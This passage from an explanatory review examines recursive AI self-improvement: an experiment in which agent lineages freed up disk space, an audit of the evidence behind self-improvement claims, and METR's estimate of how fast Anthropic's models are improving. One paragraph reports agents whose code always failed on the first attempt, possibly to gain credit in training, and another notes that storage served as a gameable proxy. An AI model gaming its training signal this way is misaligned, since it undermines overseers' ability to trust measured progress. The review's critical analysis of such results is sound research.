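| 1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| 13 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

All three improved well beyond their starting points, but Katalin then lost most of its gain. Dodgson and colleagues attribute this loss to training on a mixture of strategies that had worked at different times. They may be right, but each method had only one lineage, and chance alone can produce large differences. By version 5, Terese was taking nearly twice as much space as Miri, even though the two had used the same procedure. Dodgson and colleagues also describe Miri's improvement as potentially indefinite, but its average was 14.5 gigabytes at version 8 and 14.9 at version 13.

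The paper goes too far in claiming that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. The agents were prompted to free up space, and the researchers' program chose the training data based on the space gained, so storage was a metric like any other. An agent that damaged its environment beyond use received a new one. No lineage competed with another or died out, so the experiment had no outer loop of the kind Branwen describes.

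One of its stranger results may also have a simple cause. In later rounds, the code that Terese and Katalin wrote always failed on the first attempt. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as deliberate, because errors gave the agents more chances to explore. But the loop gave every step of a successful run equal credit, including the failed attempts, and runs with more failures added more steps to the training data. This could have trained the agents to fail first even if they had no strategy of exploring through errors.

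### How well studies test their claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked how often researchers report the evidence needed to support a claim of self-improvement. They searched for preprints up to October 2026 and coded the full text of 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence reported | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
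| Evaluation on tasks never used to select anything | 60% |
| At least two reruns of the whole loop, tested separately | 22% |

The missing reruns matter because a single run can mislead. In Zhou's experiments with Gemma, for example, the judge's pass rate rose with three random seeds but not with the other two.

The most distinctive claim is that the system has become better at improving itself. A better final product doesn't show this, because an unchanged improver can keep making progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget, and researchers compare the systems they produce. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers under these conditions.

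On its three main benchmarks, *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) calls a run recursive only if every released generation beats its predecessor on unseen tasks. It uses a gate to control releases because noisy scores can lead to the release of a generation that is no better, and because each generation may learn less than the last. This is a demanding test of whether gains accumulate, but passing it would not show that the improver itself had got better.

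The audit's percentages are uncertain. In a random sample that a person coded independently, only 45% of the self-improvement studies used untouched tasks and 14% reported two or more reruns. A study's result can be sound even if the study doesn't report the right test, so these percentages measure how well researchers support their claims, not how many claims are false.

### Are the loops at AI laboratories stalling?

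Laboratories use their current models to build the next ones, but people still choose most of the goals and approve the results. The dispute is about how much this partly automated loop speeds up progress and whether the gains are shrinking.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open language models, expects friction to cancel much of the gain, because only part of AI research is easy to automate and adding agents brings diminishing returns. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the data didn't show an intelligence explosion, and he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

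There is a simple arithmetic behind such doubts. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only about 1.15 to 1.2 times, since progress also depends on research ideas, computing power and data. If AI makes a share w of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − w + w/s)

The estimate corresponds to a share of roughly 40%. With that share, making the work 12 times as fast would make progress only 1.6 times as fast, and speeding up the same work further could not raise that above 1.7 times. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the remaining 60%.

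The largest training runs are also hard to improve through a loop because a laboratory can't repeat them many times. *No Second Run* (2026) uses smaller loops around the main run, such as fixing faults in the data or code, and revises the training recipe after two pilot runs. This keeps feedback fast, but a change that helps a pilot run may not help the full-sized one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure measures how much work Claude does, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. The report also says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

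METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the pace more directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined unreleased models for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

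The estimate depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without unreleased models, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

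Even a figure of 1 would mean progress at the old rate, not a stalled loop. On this evidence Anthropic's models are clearly still improving on the benchmarks. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Self-training also works best on such tasks, so the index could rise quickly while harder-to-measure abilities lagged behind. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison.

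It's harder still to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the advances behind Mythos Preview came without significant help from the AI models of the time. So at least one jump in capability did not come from the loop, and METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

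Staff estimates can't settle the question. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, as the formula above shows.

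METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

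Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. A swap test could answer the narrower question of whether newer models are better at building their successors. Researchers would give an older and a newer model the same research project, starting point and budget, then compare the systems the models produce, which neither the benchmark index nor the polls do.
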